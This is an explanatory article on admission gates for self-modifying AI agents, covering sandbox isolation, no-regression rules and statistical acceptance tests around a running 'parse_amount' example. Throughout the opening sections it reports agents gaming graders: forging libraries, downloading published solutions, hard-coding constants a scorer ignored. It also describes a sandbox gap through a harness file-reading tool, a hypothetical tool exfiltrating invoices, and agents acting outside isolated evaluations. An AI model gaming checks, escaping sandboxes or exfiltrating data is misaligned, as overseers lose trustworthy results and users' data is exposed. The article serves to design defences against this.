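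The revised version saves the agent's changes to the project as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy, and runs the tests there. This exposed a few solutions that passed in the agent's sandbox but failed in the fresh copy. When some agents could not download a library they needed, they forged one outside the patch. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also forged a library version.

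Clean grading also protects good work. In 44 runs with the old grader, agents' edits to supporting test files prevented the hidden tests from being installed, so the grader could not assess the solutions. In other cases, leftover compiled files made the grader load the original code instead of the agent's fix. In 13 runs of a separate experiment that tested solutions in the agent's own container, the grader crashed because the agent had rebuilt a component with one version of a program and the grader used another.

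Dan and colleagues also found that, with an open network, Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host source code in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%), and in 25 of those runs it downloaded the project the task was about. The revised rules let the sandbox reach only the service that runs the model. Earlier in the revision, a leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the main code-hosting site blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

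Copying ruins a benchmark, which is supposed to measure skill, but it is less serious for a release gate because a copied fix can still work. The greater risk is that the agent downloads unvetted code, or finds the test answers and builds a candidate around them.

A clean environment removes only what lies outside the submission. If an agent puts a fake library inside its patch, the fake is carried into the fresh copy, so Dan and colleagues inspect the patches separately. A version of `parse_amount` with stored answers for T9 and T10 would likewise pass in any sandbox. Dan and colleagues also leave a gap in their network lock by reopening the network while the tests run, because 32 tasks need to download something then. A tool gate can avoid this by putting every permitted library into the image beforehand.

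### The whole design in one system

*Infinity Machine* combines most of these measures. Its agents look for better solutions to open problems in mathematics, computing and astronomy, and the system can also revise its own prompts and tools. By default, each sandbox has no network access, no credentials and a system disk that the agent can't write to, and the system scores solutions in a separate sandbox.

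The system has a fixed part, which includes the scoring programs, the budget and the gate, and an editable part, which includes prompts and tools. A proposed self-modification may change at most 12 files, all of them editable, and the gate rejects it before any scoring if a single byte of a protected file differs. A working agent can also ask for a new tool, which a second agent writes along with tests. The fixed part reruns those tests before anyone may use the tool.

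There is little evidence yet on how well the gate handles self-modifications, because it has graded only one that the system wrote itself. That change added four pieces of advice to the system's notes. The system's score on the main tasks rose slightly, from 0.927 to 0.944, but its running cost doubled, and the gate rejected the change for exceeding the cost limit.

More evidence on the isolation comes from 104 recorded runs by agents working on research problems. The developer saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, though nobody searched the records systematically for such attempts. But agents exploited weak scoring rules four times. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. An agent appeared to cut its network from five adjustable numbers to one by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer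 didn't count.

No sandbox could have prevented this, because the agent didn't tamper with anything and submitted an ordinary solution to a scorer that measured the wrong thing. In its final message, the agent noted that a reviewer might object to the constants, and in another of the four cases an agent had written its plan in its notebook. The developer first found the problems through the scores and concluded that reading the notebooks would have been an easy way to spot them.

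A later error was harder to notice. In a run without human help, an agent wrote a scoring program for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Fewer comparisons are better, but the system's scoring ranked shorter networks lower. The automatic checks confirmed that the program accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, and a second agent failed to fool it with 23 deliberately bad submissions. None of the checks tested whether a better network got a better score. The run found no improvement, so the error didn't produce a false result.

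These failures concern the quality of the tests, which isolation can't improve. They show that a gate can protect its scoring program from every kind of interference and still get wrong results from it.

### Gaps that nobody notices

A sandbox can also cover less than its owner believes. Hickey used the operating system's sandbox to keep agents away from credentials and the benchmark's own files. The sandbox applied to shell commands and any programs they started, but the agents' harness also had a built-in file-reading tool that ran outside it.

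The sandbox had passed Hickey's test before the runs, but the test tried to read forbidden files only through the shell and a program started from it, both of which the sandbox covered. To confirm that the harness's built-in tool could bypass the sandbox, Hickey planted a file containing recognisable text. The agent read the file with that tool and repeated the text in its final message. After Hickey added matching rules for the harness's own tools, the agent reported that it couldn't read the file.

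The records show no agent exploiting the gap. In 278 runs from one part of the benchmark, no agent pointed the file reader at a forbidden location. One agent in another part did, but the file it requested didn't exist, and Hickey discarded the run. This is reassuring about those agents, but it is weak evidence of what a more determined one would have done.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a sandboxed "bash tool", which runs shell commands. A reader could easily take that to mean the whole agent is sandboxed. There was a worse misunderstanding elsewhere in Hickey's project, where the notes in one grading program described it as sandboxed when it had been running without a sandbox.

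A gate for `parse_amount` could have the same kind of gap. Suppose a separate program loads the candidate's file to show reviewers the tool's description. Loading the file runs its code, so the candidate would run outside the sandbox before any test. InfoQ describes a similar flaw in Claude Code, where a settings file in a downloaded project could start a command before the user had decided whether to trust the project. The fix was to read such files only after that decision.

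It therefore makes sense to test the sandbox through every route by which the candidate's code could run or reach data, and to repeat the tests when the harness changes. Hickey's system will not start unless the latest tests have passed, which is a good rule as long as they cover the right routes. Large companies have had trouble with isolation too. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside evaluations that the companies had meant to isolate.

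### What appears only in real use

Even a sandbox without gaps shows only how a candidate behaves under the conditions inside it. Real invoices may contain a number format that none of the ten tests includes, such as the Swiss 1'234.50.

The difference is larger for tools that depend on outside data. With the network off, the gate has to replace the outside service with recorded or invented replies. One project in *AgentEvolver* was a website that displayed astronomical data. Its data source returned the expected number of entries, and they looked plausible on screen, but they covered the wrong dates. A revised tool now rejects data with the wrong dates. A sandbox test built on a correct recorded reply would not have revealed the need for that check.

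Test conditions can also be too regular. One of the hardware designs in *Infinity Machine*, a circuit for multiplying matrices, works only if its input arrives in a particular pattern. The design passed every check because the test program always supplies the input in that pattern, but another program that uses the circuit might not.

The sandbox's restricted permissions can also hide harmful behavior from the tests. Suppose a version of `parse_amount` secretly copies invoices to an outside address. The sandbox blocks the connection, and if the code ignores the error, all ten tests can still pass. The gate should therefore log blocked attempts and reject any version that makes one. But if a version tries to connect only when the input contains a certain customer's name, the log will show nothing unless a test includes that name.

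If `parse_amount` runs under the same limits after release, the connection will fail then too. Some tools can't work under such limits. A tool that makes payments, for example, needs access to a real account, and a test run without that access gives no direct evidence of how the tool will use the account.

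## The no-regression rule: keep every passed test and pass more

After the sandbox runs both versions of a tool, the gate has test results for the incumbent and the candidate. The choice is easy when one version passes every test the other passes and more. But many rewrites pass some new tests and fail some that the incumbent passed, so the outcome depends on the gate's rule.

### The rule and its guarantee

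Write P(v) for the pass set of a version v, which is the set of tests that v passes. For the current `parse_amount`, P(incumbent) = {T1, …, T8}. A regression is a test in P(incumbent) that is missing from P(candidate), and a fix is a test in P(candidate) that is missing from P(incumbent). The gate admits a candidate only if

P(incumbent) ⊊ P(candidate),

which means that the incumbent's pass set is a proper subset of the candidate's, with no regressions and at least one fix.

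If each test gives the same result every time and the suite stays fixed, the rule comes with a guarantee. Let v0 be the version in use at the start, v1 to vk the releases after it, and n the number of tests.

1. Every release satisfies the rule, so P(v0) ⊊ P(v1) ⊊ … ⊊ P(vk), and a test that one version passes is in the pass set of every later version.
2. Each pass set has at least one test more than the one before and none has more than n, so k ≤ n − |P(v0)| ≤ n.

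Under this rule, a new release never fails a test that an earlier one passed, and a fixed suite of n tests allows at most n releases. `parse_amount` starts with eight passes out of ten, so it can have at most two releases before somebody has to add a test. The gate only needs to compare a candidate with the incumbent, because a candidate that keeps all the incumbent's passes also keeps those of every earlier version.

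Both conditions matter. A test that passes on one run and fails on the next can't be classed as simply passed or failed, so tests with random outcomes need statistics as well as this rule. Adding a test preserves the guarantee for the old tests and allows at most one more release, but deleting or editing a test ends the guarantee for that test. The proof also covers only the ten texts in the suite, not others such as £1,300.

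### Three rewrites of `parse_amount`

| Version | Passes | Total | Regressions | Fixes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | T1 to T8 | 8 | | | in use |
| A | T1 to T9 | 9 | none | T9 | admit |
| B | T1 to T7, T9, T10 | 9 | T8 | T9, T10 | reject |
| C | T1 to T8, with faster code | 8 | none | none | reject |

Candidate A reads continental amounts but still misreads sums in brackets. It keeps every test already passed and also passes T9, so the gate admits it. Candidate B is the earlier rewrite that turns £1,200 into 1.2, and the gate rejects it because it no longer passes T8. Both candidates pass the same number of tests, so a gate that compared only totals could not distinguish them.

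Candidate C gives the same answers as the incumbent in less time. The gate rejects it too, since it fixes no test.

The order in which candidates arrive can change whether the gate accepts them. Suppose a second agent, also starting from the incumbent, writes a version that fixes T10 but not T9. This version would satisfy the rule if compared with the incumbent, but if A is already in use, it would lose T9, and the gate has to reject it until someone combines the two fixes.

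### Improvements that fix no test

C might still be worth having, and the simplest way to admit it is to write a new test first. If a company needs to read 10,000 amounts in a second and the incumbent takes three seconds, someone can add that requirement as T11. The incumbent fails T11 and C passes it, so C now satisfies the rule. Timings vary a little from run to run, so the time limit should leave a wide margin.

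Security repairs can work the same way. If a very long string of digits makes the incumbent hang, that string becomes a test with a time limit. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out a method for specifying and testing company agents, lets developers add regression cases but never remove them. Under that rule, every later version would be tested for the repaired failure. Someone other than the agent has to approve new tests, because an agent that could add them freely could make any rewrite look like a gain by adding a test that only the rewrite passes.

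Clean-ups are harder, because no test fails when code is merely untidy. They need a separate rule that allows equality:

P(incumbent) ⊆ P(candidate).

Allowing releases that pass no new tests removes the limit on the number of releases. An agent could rearrange the same code forever, and each rearrangement might break something that no test covers. It also relies more on the tests, since such a release has no measured gain to offset that risk.

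*Small but Mighty* (2026) measured how well tests catch changes in behaviour. GPT-5.4 rewrote eight modules of a small open-source coding agent, with aims such as less delay or cleaner structure. Some rewrites were meant to preserve the module's behaviour and others to change it, and 470 remained after two people checked each one. The project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of the behaviour-changing rewrites. A suite generated from the original module rejected 59.9%, but also wrongly rejected 10 of the 253 behaviour-preserving rewrites (4.0%).

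Even the better suite therefore let through about two in five rewrites that changed what the module did. For a function like `parse_amount`, the gate can easily add a check that runs the incumbent and C on several thousand old invoices and requires identical output. This check doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers.

A gate can apply other limits alongside the test rule. For example, the gate in *Infinity Machine* rejects any version that costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent. It rejected a self-written change that cost 2.02 times as much. Without such a limit, a version of A that took a minute per invoice could pass if it stayed within the sandbox's time limit.

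A useless change can also be accepted alongside a useful one, because the rule applies to the candidate as a whole. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that write guards against mistakes the agent never made. A rule requiring strict improvement rejected such a guard when it was submitted alone. But in 2 of 60 runs, the guard was submitted with real fixes that together improved the score, and it was still present in the last round. Submitting one change at a time makes this less likely.

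### A higher total, or a few losses allowed

Many published gates are looser than the strict rule. The simplest alternative accepts any candidate with a higher total or average. This also limits the number of releases, since the total can rise only a limited number of times, but it can release a candidate, such as B, that fails a test the current version passes.

The gate could also allow a tolerance, accepting a candidate with a few regressions if it has enough fixes. But the regressions can add up. If each release brings three fixes and two regressions, ten releases raise the total by ten but may break up to twenty tests that once passed. If the gate doesn't require a net gain, releases can also undo each other, with one fixing T9 but breaking T8 and the next doing the reverse.

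Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, worked out when a tolerance still guarantees an overall improvement. Let Z be the share of tasks on which the current agent fails, and L the amount that the candidate's gains on those tasks add to the overall average. Let δ be the largest average change that the gate tolerates on tasks that now succeed. Then

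overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, losses on previously passed tasks can lower its overall pass rate by at most 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. A candidate is therefore sure to help if it fixes more than one in five of the failing tasks, which adds more than 4 points. If the agent later improves and fails only 4% of its tasks, losses could lower the pass rate by 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points. Fixing every remaining failure would add only 4 points, so no candidate could meet the condition.

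Cai and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. They show that a gate can exceed it by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest losses the tolerance allows. Setting δ to zero also removes the ceiling. The condition then becomes L > 0, which is the strict rule when tests are deterministic.

There is some evidence that guarding against regressions raises final scores as well. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, let an agent write short instructions for itself while it worked with simulated medical records. Their gate tries each proposed edit on up to 36 earlier cases, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. The edit must bring a net gain, and it must not increase the number of failures among the cases the agent had passed. They then removed parts of the gate and measured the agent on held-out tasks, using the open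 model gpt-oss-120b:

| Gate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Net gain and a limit on regressions | 88.8% |
| Net gain only | 81.8% |
| Fixes only, regressions ignored | 80.2% |
| No gate, applying every edit, up to four per round | 63.5% |
| No gate, applying every edit, one per round | 40.1% |
| No self-written instructions at all | 40.6% |

Without a gate, an agent that accepted every instruction it wrote, one per round, did no better than an agent with no such instructions. The extra computing doesn't explain the difference the gate makes, because accuracy was only about 70% when the system ran all the checks but ignored their results. The lower rows in this comparison are less certain than they look, because the ablations used three runs each and the results for "fixes only" had a standard deviation of 13.7 points.

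GRASP limits only the number of failures, so an edit can break one case if it repairs another in the same group, which the strict rule forbids.

*SAGE* (2026) reports a similar benefit from comparing results item by item. It replaced a gate based on the average score with one that counts losses more heavily than gains and accepts an edit only when its gains are statistically reliable. The regression rate fell in 19 of 20 settings, in one case from 36.5% to zero, and the final score was the highest in all 20. Both papers gate written instructions, so they support checking for regressions in general more than any particular rule for code.

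### Eleven decisions by a working gate

*AgentDevel*, published in January 2026, gives the fullest record of how a gate handles mixed results. Its pipeline can change an agent's prompts, code and tool wrappers. The paper defines regressions and fixes as before, calling them pass-to-fail and fail-to-pass "flips", but its gate uses them differently. The gate treats regressions as the main risk and fixes as evidence of progress, and it checks whether the fixes are among the failures that the candidate was meant to repair. *AgentDevel* sets no universal thresholds for these criteria.

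On StableToolBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the pipeline produced eleven candidates:

| Round | Fixes | Regressions | Net change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | +34 | accepted |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | +25 | accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | +14 | rejected |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | +22 | accepted |
| 5 | 18 | 4 | +14 | accepted |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | +9 | accepted |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | −6 | rejected |
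| 8 | 8 | 2 | +6 | accepted |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | +4 | accepted |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | +3 | accepted |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | −1 | rejected |

Round 3 had more fixes than any other candidate, and a gate based only on the total would have released it. Its net change was the same as round 5's, but it broke 28 working examples, compared with four in round 5. Round 3 is the only one of the eleven decisions on which *AgentDevel* and a higher-total rule would differ.

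Each of the eight accepted candidates had between two and five regressions, so the strict rule would have rejected them all. Together they brought 142 fixes and 25 regressions, and the agent's score on the benchmark's main measure rose from 54.0% to 73.5%. The strict rule would have blocked at least the first release, and the later candidates would then have been different because each one builds on the last accepted version.

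Some of those 25 regressions may be due to chance. The reported rates suggest that the official version passed roughly 700 examples. Because the tests run a whole agent that includes a language model, a few of those examples could easily fail if the same code were run again.

*AgentDevel* also tried its pipeline with and without the gate on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites:

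| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 214 | 230 |
| Regressions | 18 | 95 |
| Regression rate | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Bad releases | 0 | 4 |
| Passes on development examples | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Final score on held-out test | 34.2 | 35.0 |

The gate cut regressions by about four-fifths and seems to have lowered the final score little, if at all. The 0.8-point difference is too small to mean much. The paper reports the full pipeline's WebArena score as 35.5 in its main results and 34.2 in this comparison, and doesn't explain this larger gap of 1.3 points.

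The count of bad releases is weaker evidence than it appears. A release counts as bad if its regressions exceed a preset threshold, which the paper does not state. A gate that rejects candidates with many regressions will naturally let through few bad releases. The paper also counts regressions on the development examples, which the pipeline uses to write its candidates. The agent passed 78.5% of those examples but only about a third of the held-out tasks, so it is unclear how many regressions the gate would have spared users.

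### When rules pass one by one and performance still falls

The *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, from September 2026, applies a similar gate to behavioural rules, which are written instructions such as checking a file path before deleting anything. The results therefore apply only indirectly to tool code. After a failure, the agent writes a rule, and the system replays up to three past failures and up to two protected cases with the new rule. Scores run from 0 to 1. The rule passes only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and lowers no score on any replayed case by 0.05 or more.

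This tolerance limits the size of each loss. The system compares each replay with the score it recorded when it first saved the case, so small losses on that case can't add up unnoticed across admissions.

Across 16 runs, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system admitted 1,244. The rejected rules include the 211 described earlier that repaired their target but harmed protected behaviour. Some of the 211 may have been rejected by chance, since nobody measured how often a second replay would give the same result. Still, self-modification seems to commonly produce repairs that cause harm elsewhere.

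On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the system could not replay cases, so it only checked whether the original failure recurred in the next three sessions and did not test protected behaviour. It admitted all 70 rules proposed there, and a gate that never rejects anything provides little protection. The tasks differ from those in the other benchmarks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

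Performance could also fall even after every rule had passed. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the agent began 0.017 points ahead of the same agent without the system. By the last quarter of the tasks, it was 0.016 points behind, and the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. This was the only clear decline among the five setups with such data, and three trended upward.

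The result does not contradict the guarantee, whose main conditions are deterministic outcomes and a replay of the whole suite. Here the outcomes were random, and the gate replayed at most two protected cases. A second check replayed every saved case, but it tested for drops of 0.05 on individual cases and could miss a smaller decline spread over many tasks.

The study suggests two possible causes. A long list of rules may distract the model, or rules that work alone may conflict when combined. A tool rewrite is less exposed to both problems because the new version replaces the old one instead of adding to it. Tools can still interact. Suppose a payment tool adds the minus sign to bracketed sums itself because the incumbent `parse_amount` fails on them. A correct fix for T10 would then cause the sign to be added twice. Tests of `parse_amount` alone would not reveal this, so the suite should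 include some tasks that use several tools together.

The study also does not show how much the gate helped, because it included no run in which rules took effect without the admission test. The agents with the system scored higher in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear.

### Does the strict rule trap the agent?

A rule that accepts only improvements can leave a tool stuck at a local optimum, a version that no small change improves but a larger change could. Suppose the best way to read every format is to work out an invoice's country first and then parse the number. The first draft of that design might fail T6, which the incumbent passes, even though a later draft would pass every test. The gate would reject the first draft, and an agent that always restarted from the incumbent might never write the later one.

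*HarnessX* (2026) offers evidence that this happens. Its gate has a "seesaw constraint", which rejects any change that breaks a task the system has solved before. On GAIA, a varied set of questions for general assistants, a system limited to one harness stopped improving. The lineage of Zhang and colleagues' best agent also supports this, because two of its ancestors scored below their own parents.

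The usual reply is that the agent can still build on a rejected candidate in its own workspace, because the gate only decides what users run. To choose which versions to keep, *SpecForge* (2026) compares their pass rates on each part of the task and archives a new version unless an existing one does at least as well on every part. By this standard, B belongs in the archive because it passes T9 and T10, which the incumbent fails. C would stay out because it passes no test that the incumbent fails.

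An agent that picks B from the archive can see that T8 is its only failure. It could then add a condition that treats a comma followed by exactly three digits as a thousands separator. The revised version reads £1,200 correctly and still passes T9 and T10, so it passes all ten tests and the gate admits it. Users never had to work with the faulty version. Moll and colleagues' system includes this step. When the best edit in a round causes any regression, the model that wrote it gets a chance to narrow it before release.

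*HarnessX* offers another option when a change helps some tasks and harms others. The system can keep both versions and send each task to the one that has done better on similar tasks. Each version then has to avoid regressions only on the tasks it receives. On GAIA, this restored progress, with a 13.6% gain over 15 rounds and no decline along the way. For `parse_amount`, it would mean one tool for British invoices and another for continental ones. The system would then need a sorter for the invoices, with its own tests, because a sorting mistake would bring the old error back.

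Progress can stall because a gate lacks evidence of gains, as well as because it is too strict. Cai and colleagues had a model propose 288 changes to an agent that solves data-science problems. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the proposals appeared to meet the target for improvement, depending on how the model produced them. The gate accepted only two, even though its limit on changes to previously successful tasks was very loose. Further testing confirmed only one rejected candidate as an improvement, and the gate had rejected that candidate for lack of evidence of a gain. Running more tests might have helped, but loosening the rule on regressions would not have.

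The reply fails when a test is wrong. If T7 required zero for "no charge" and the incumbent returned zero, every candidate that correctly reported "no amount" would count as a regression, however much it was revised outside the released line. A person would have to correct the test. The reply also fails when two groups of users want different answers for the same text, because no single version can pass both their tests.

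For a tool with quick and repeatable tests, the strict rule can stay, and the local-optimum objection is mainly a reason to keep an archive. The objection is stronger when the rule is applied to whole agents, which have hundreds of slow tests whose results vary. *AgentDevel*'s eight accepted releases suggest that a gate that allows no regressions might never let a release through.

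## When test results vary by chance

The no-regression rule's guarantee holds only if tests give the same result every time. When results vary, the set of passing tests recorded for a version is only one of many that the same code could have produced. A gate that compares two such sets will, by chance, reject some good candidates and admit some worthless ones.

### Tests of the tool and tasks for the agent

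A unit test calls a tool directly with a fixed input and checks the output. All ten tests of `parse_amount` are unit tests, and they give the same result on every run because the function only processes text. Tools that rely on a network, a language model or a clock are less predictable, but recorded network replies, canned model answers and generous time limits usually remove the variation.

An agent task gives the whole agent a job, such as adding up thirty invoices, and checks the outcome. The model picks its own steps, so two runs with identical tools can end differently. The task can't use canned model replies, because its purpose is to test how the model uses the tool. A gate needs some of these tasks because a rewritten tool can pass every unit test and still make the agent fail, for example by returning an error message that the model misreads.

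It makes sense to keep the unit tests under the strict rule and judge the agent tasks statistically. Running the incumbent many times shows which tests vary. If a test fails 1% of the time, 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Running the `parse_amount` tests 300 times takes moments, but running every agent task that often would cost far too much.

### What luck does to the strict rule

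Suppose the incumbent has passed 200 agent tasks, each of which fails by chance 1% of the time. An equally good candidate shows no regression only if all 200 go well again:

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

The gate therefore rejects about seven in eight candidates that are just as good as the incumbent. It rejects real improvements at the same rate, because they must also complete the 200 tasks without a chance failure.

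The usual remedy is a retry, which counts a task as passed if either of two attempts succeeds. The chance of failing twice is 0.01%, so the equally good candidate now passes the gate 98% of the time (0.9999^200). But retries also hide real damage. If a rewrite lowers a task's reliability from 100% to 70%, the task still passes 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²).

Chance also produces false fixes. If the incumbent fails a task that passes by luck 10% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 worthless proposals will appear to fix it (1 − 0.9^20). Allowing one retry raises that probability to almost 99%, because a lucky pass on either attempt counts. A better rule would be to require three passes in a row before counting a fix, which cuts the probability to about 2%. However, a real repair that works nine times in ten would then fail the check 27% of the time.

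### Damage that builds up behind retries

A retry is most misleading when a series of edits each does a little harm. Suppose five edits in turn each take ten points off the reliability of one task:

| Reliability after the edit | Chance of passing with one retry |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 96% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 50% | 75% |

Multiplying the right-hand column gives 54%. More often than not, the task passes all five checks while its reliability halves.

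*HarnessX* reports a case of this kind. Its rule against losing solved tasks allows two attempts at each task. In one experiment, a verifier checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rules in telecoms conversations. The system added another reminder to the agent's setup in each of rounds 2 to 6. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict.

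In round 7, the model that reviews edits noted that the last five were all of one type. It approved a sixth anyway, because earlier forecasts of which tasks would improve had mostly been correct and the record showed no regressions. Compliance fell 14 points to 80.7%. The system recovered by round 9, after a structural edit replaced the accumulated reminders.

According to *HarnessX*, the losses were too small for a two-attempt check to detect. That seems to be only part of the explanation. The overall score had already fallen from 100% to 94.7% before the sixth edit, which is hard to reconcile with a record of no regressions. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier version, as well as with the latest one, would probably have revealed the decline sooner.

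The same doubt applies to a larger decline in *HarnessX*. On the GAIA questions, a single harness for GPT-5.4 peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds, a net loss of about 25 of 103 tasks. The paper again attributes the decline to small hidden losses, but a working check on every solved task should have caught at least some of those 25.

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) give a bound on accumulated loss in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*. If each later release may worsen results on some older group of tasks by up to ε, the total loss after k releases can reach kε, even if every measurement is perfect.

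### Paired runs: counting wins and losses

A statistical gate starts by running both versions afresh on the same tasks. Both are rerun because an old pass may have been lucky, and fresh runs give both versions the same chance of bad luck. Using the same tasks prevents a candidate from scoring higher merely because its tasks were easier.

The gate ignores tasks on which the two versions agree, and counts each fix as a win and each regression as a loss. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. The gate in *SAGE* works out how often fair tosses would give the candidate at least as many wins as it actually got, and accepts only if that chance is small. With a limit of 5%, the results look like this:

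| Wins | Losses | Chance of a result this good from equal versions | Convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 36% | no |
| 4 | 0 | 6.3% | no |
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% | yes |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4% | yes |

A gate that compared totals would accept all four.

If *SAGE* counts each loss double, the candidate must win clearly more than two-thirds of the disagreements, and it needs eight wins even with no losses. A separate cap limits the share of previously solved tasks that the candidate may break.

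Across the 20 settings in *SAGE*, final scores averaged 8.73 points higher with a task-by-task comparison of versions and a significance test than with a gate that checked only the average score. The comparison, which shows which tasks broke, added 6.20 of those points, and the test added the other 2.53. *SAGE* gives no ranges for these scores, so the 2.53-point gain is less certain, although the test helped in every setting.

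This method needs enough tasks that the incumbent fails. The incumbent `parse_amount` fails only two tests, so a candidate can beat it on at most two, and two wins out of two happen by chance a quarter of the time. Its unit tests don't need the method, because one run is enough to confirm a repeatable fix. But a statistical gate will rarely accept any candidate if the incumbent almost always succeeds on the suite of agent tasks.

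### A test that stays valid however often one looks

The calculation in *SAGE* assumes that the number of tasks is fixed in advance. An ordinary test becomes unreliable if testers check the result after every task and stop once it looks convincing, which they may want to do because agent tasks are expensive. Two identical versions will sometimes differ by luck, and anyone who keeps checking for long enough will eventually see a difference large enough to declare a winner.

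An anytime-valid test permits this kind of checking. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, builds one as a betting game:

1. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. At each disagreement between the versions, it bets half of what it has on the candidate. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
3. If the money reaches 20, the gate accepts the candidate and stops.
4. If the tasks run out first, the gate rejects the candidate.

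The target is 20 because the allowed error rate is 5%, or 1/20. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the gate's expected money never rises above its initial 1. If the gate had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, stopping there every time would raise its expected money above 1, which is impossible with such bets. This 5% limit is Ville's inequality, and it holds no matter when the gate stops.

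Eight straight wins bring the money to 25.6, which is enough. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. The one-off calculation needed only five straight wins for the same 5% limit, so being able to check the results at any time requires three more wins.

ZayxShawn tried the method on small open models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. The gate tested each edit on 40 problems, and ZayxShawn then used 120 separate problems to check whether accepted edits had really helped. The gate used for comparison accepted any edit that raised the score on the 40 problems.

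In one set-up, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction so that removing it was the only large improvement. The rival gate accepted about three edits per run, of which 30 to 42% brought no real gain. *PACE* accepted only the removal and ran about 18% fewer problems. In another set-up, no large improvement existed and the agent's answers varied from run to run. The rival gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, at least 72% of them worthless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. *PACE* accepted fewer than one edit per run.

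These results are good evidence against accepting every rise in a noisy score. They are weaker evidence for the betting game, because an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems was as good at finding the planted improvement and nearly as good at ignoring noise. The planted improvement was also very large, at over 50 points. The experiments cover only prompts on one family of small models, with three to five runs per setting, and ZayxShawn says that the case for code and larger systems rests on the method's design.

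### An error budget shared across proposals

The 5% limit in *PACE* applies to each candidate separately. If an agent submits 20 worthless candidates and each independently has a 5% chance of acceptance, the gate has a 64% chance of releasing at least one. *SAGE* has the same limitation.

An error budget limits the probability of any false acceptance in a whole series of decisions. The simplest version divides the budget equally, so a 5% budget for 20 proposals gives each one 0.25%. If the number of proposals isn't known in advance, each share can be smaller than the last. The first proposal might get 1/2 of the budget, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the kth 1/(k(k+1)). These shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however many proposals there are.

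For *PACE*'s betting game, a smaller share means a higher target. The twentieth proposal would face these requirements:

| Budget | Allowed error for proposal 20 | Money needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every proposal | 5% | 20 | 8 |
| 5% divided among 20 | 0.25% | 400 | 15 |
| 5% with shrinking shares | 0.012% | 8,400 | 23 |

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a full architecture built on such a budget. After each round, a controller writes a certificate that records the decision, the measurements behind it and the budget spent. The decision can be to accept, hold or reject, or to report that the system found no solution. The certificates form a ledger that an auditor can check later. The gate for harness edits builds on an earlier design, the Statistical Gödel Machine, and uses a harmonic schedule, under which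 the allowances shrink over time.

Sengupta left that gate out of the live coding runs because it took too long, so those runs did not test how well it works. The other mechanisms raised the number of solved problems from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. A net gain of four is unconvincing under the paired test, even if the system lost no problem it had solved before. Sengupta also leaves open whether the borrowed guarantees still hold when an agent's changes alter the data the gate uses to evaluate it.

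*Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* reports a test of a shared budget over streams of 200 proposals. With naive repeated testing, 6.1% of the accepted edits were harmful, compared with 0.008% with the budget. A gate can also lower this share by accepting very few edits, so the figure is most informative alongside the number of good edits accepted.

ZayxShawn argues against correcting across rounds. In the *PACE* experiments, a gate with one such correction sometimes missed the planted improvement altogether. The Statistical Gödel Machine controls the chance of any false acceptance because it treats an accepted edit as irreversible. The better approach depends on how much damage a bad release does before someone can undo it. A 5% chance of false acceptance per proposal may be fine for a tool that rearranges notes, but a tool that makes payments justifies the shared error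 budget.

A budget doesn't solve the problem of reusing the same tasks. As an agent learns which edits passed, it can start to fit those tasks, and the comparisons are then no longer independent. Wei and colleagues point out that hiding the tasks or correcting for the number of comparisons does not remove this dependence. Their admission rule requires fresh tasks in every round.

### When adoption is provably safe

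Cai and colleagues prove a guarantee for agents whose results vary. They compare expected scores, meaning the average over many runs, and call an adoption reliable if it raises the expected score over all user tasks. The proof needs three main conditions:

- Every task has a score between 0 and 1.
- The mix of tasks that users bring stays the same whichever version is in use.
- The validation tasks are a proper sample of that mix, with new reference data after each adoption.

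The gate then measures the candidate's gain on tasks that now fail and its average change, up or down, on tasks that now succeed. As before, Z is the share of failures and δ is the largest average change the gate tolerates. Let τ be the smallest gain the gate will accept. Each measured quantity has a margin of error, written ε with a subscript: L for the gain, D for the change and Z for the failure rate. The gate accepts if the gain is at least τ, the change is at most δ, and

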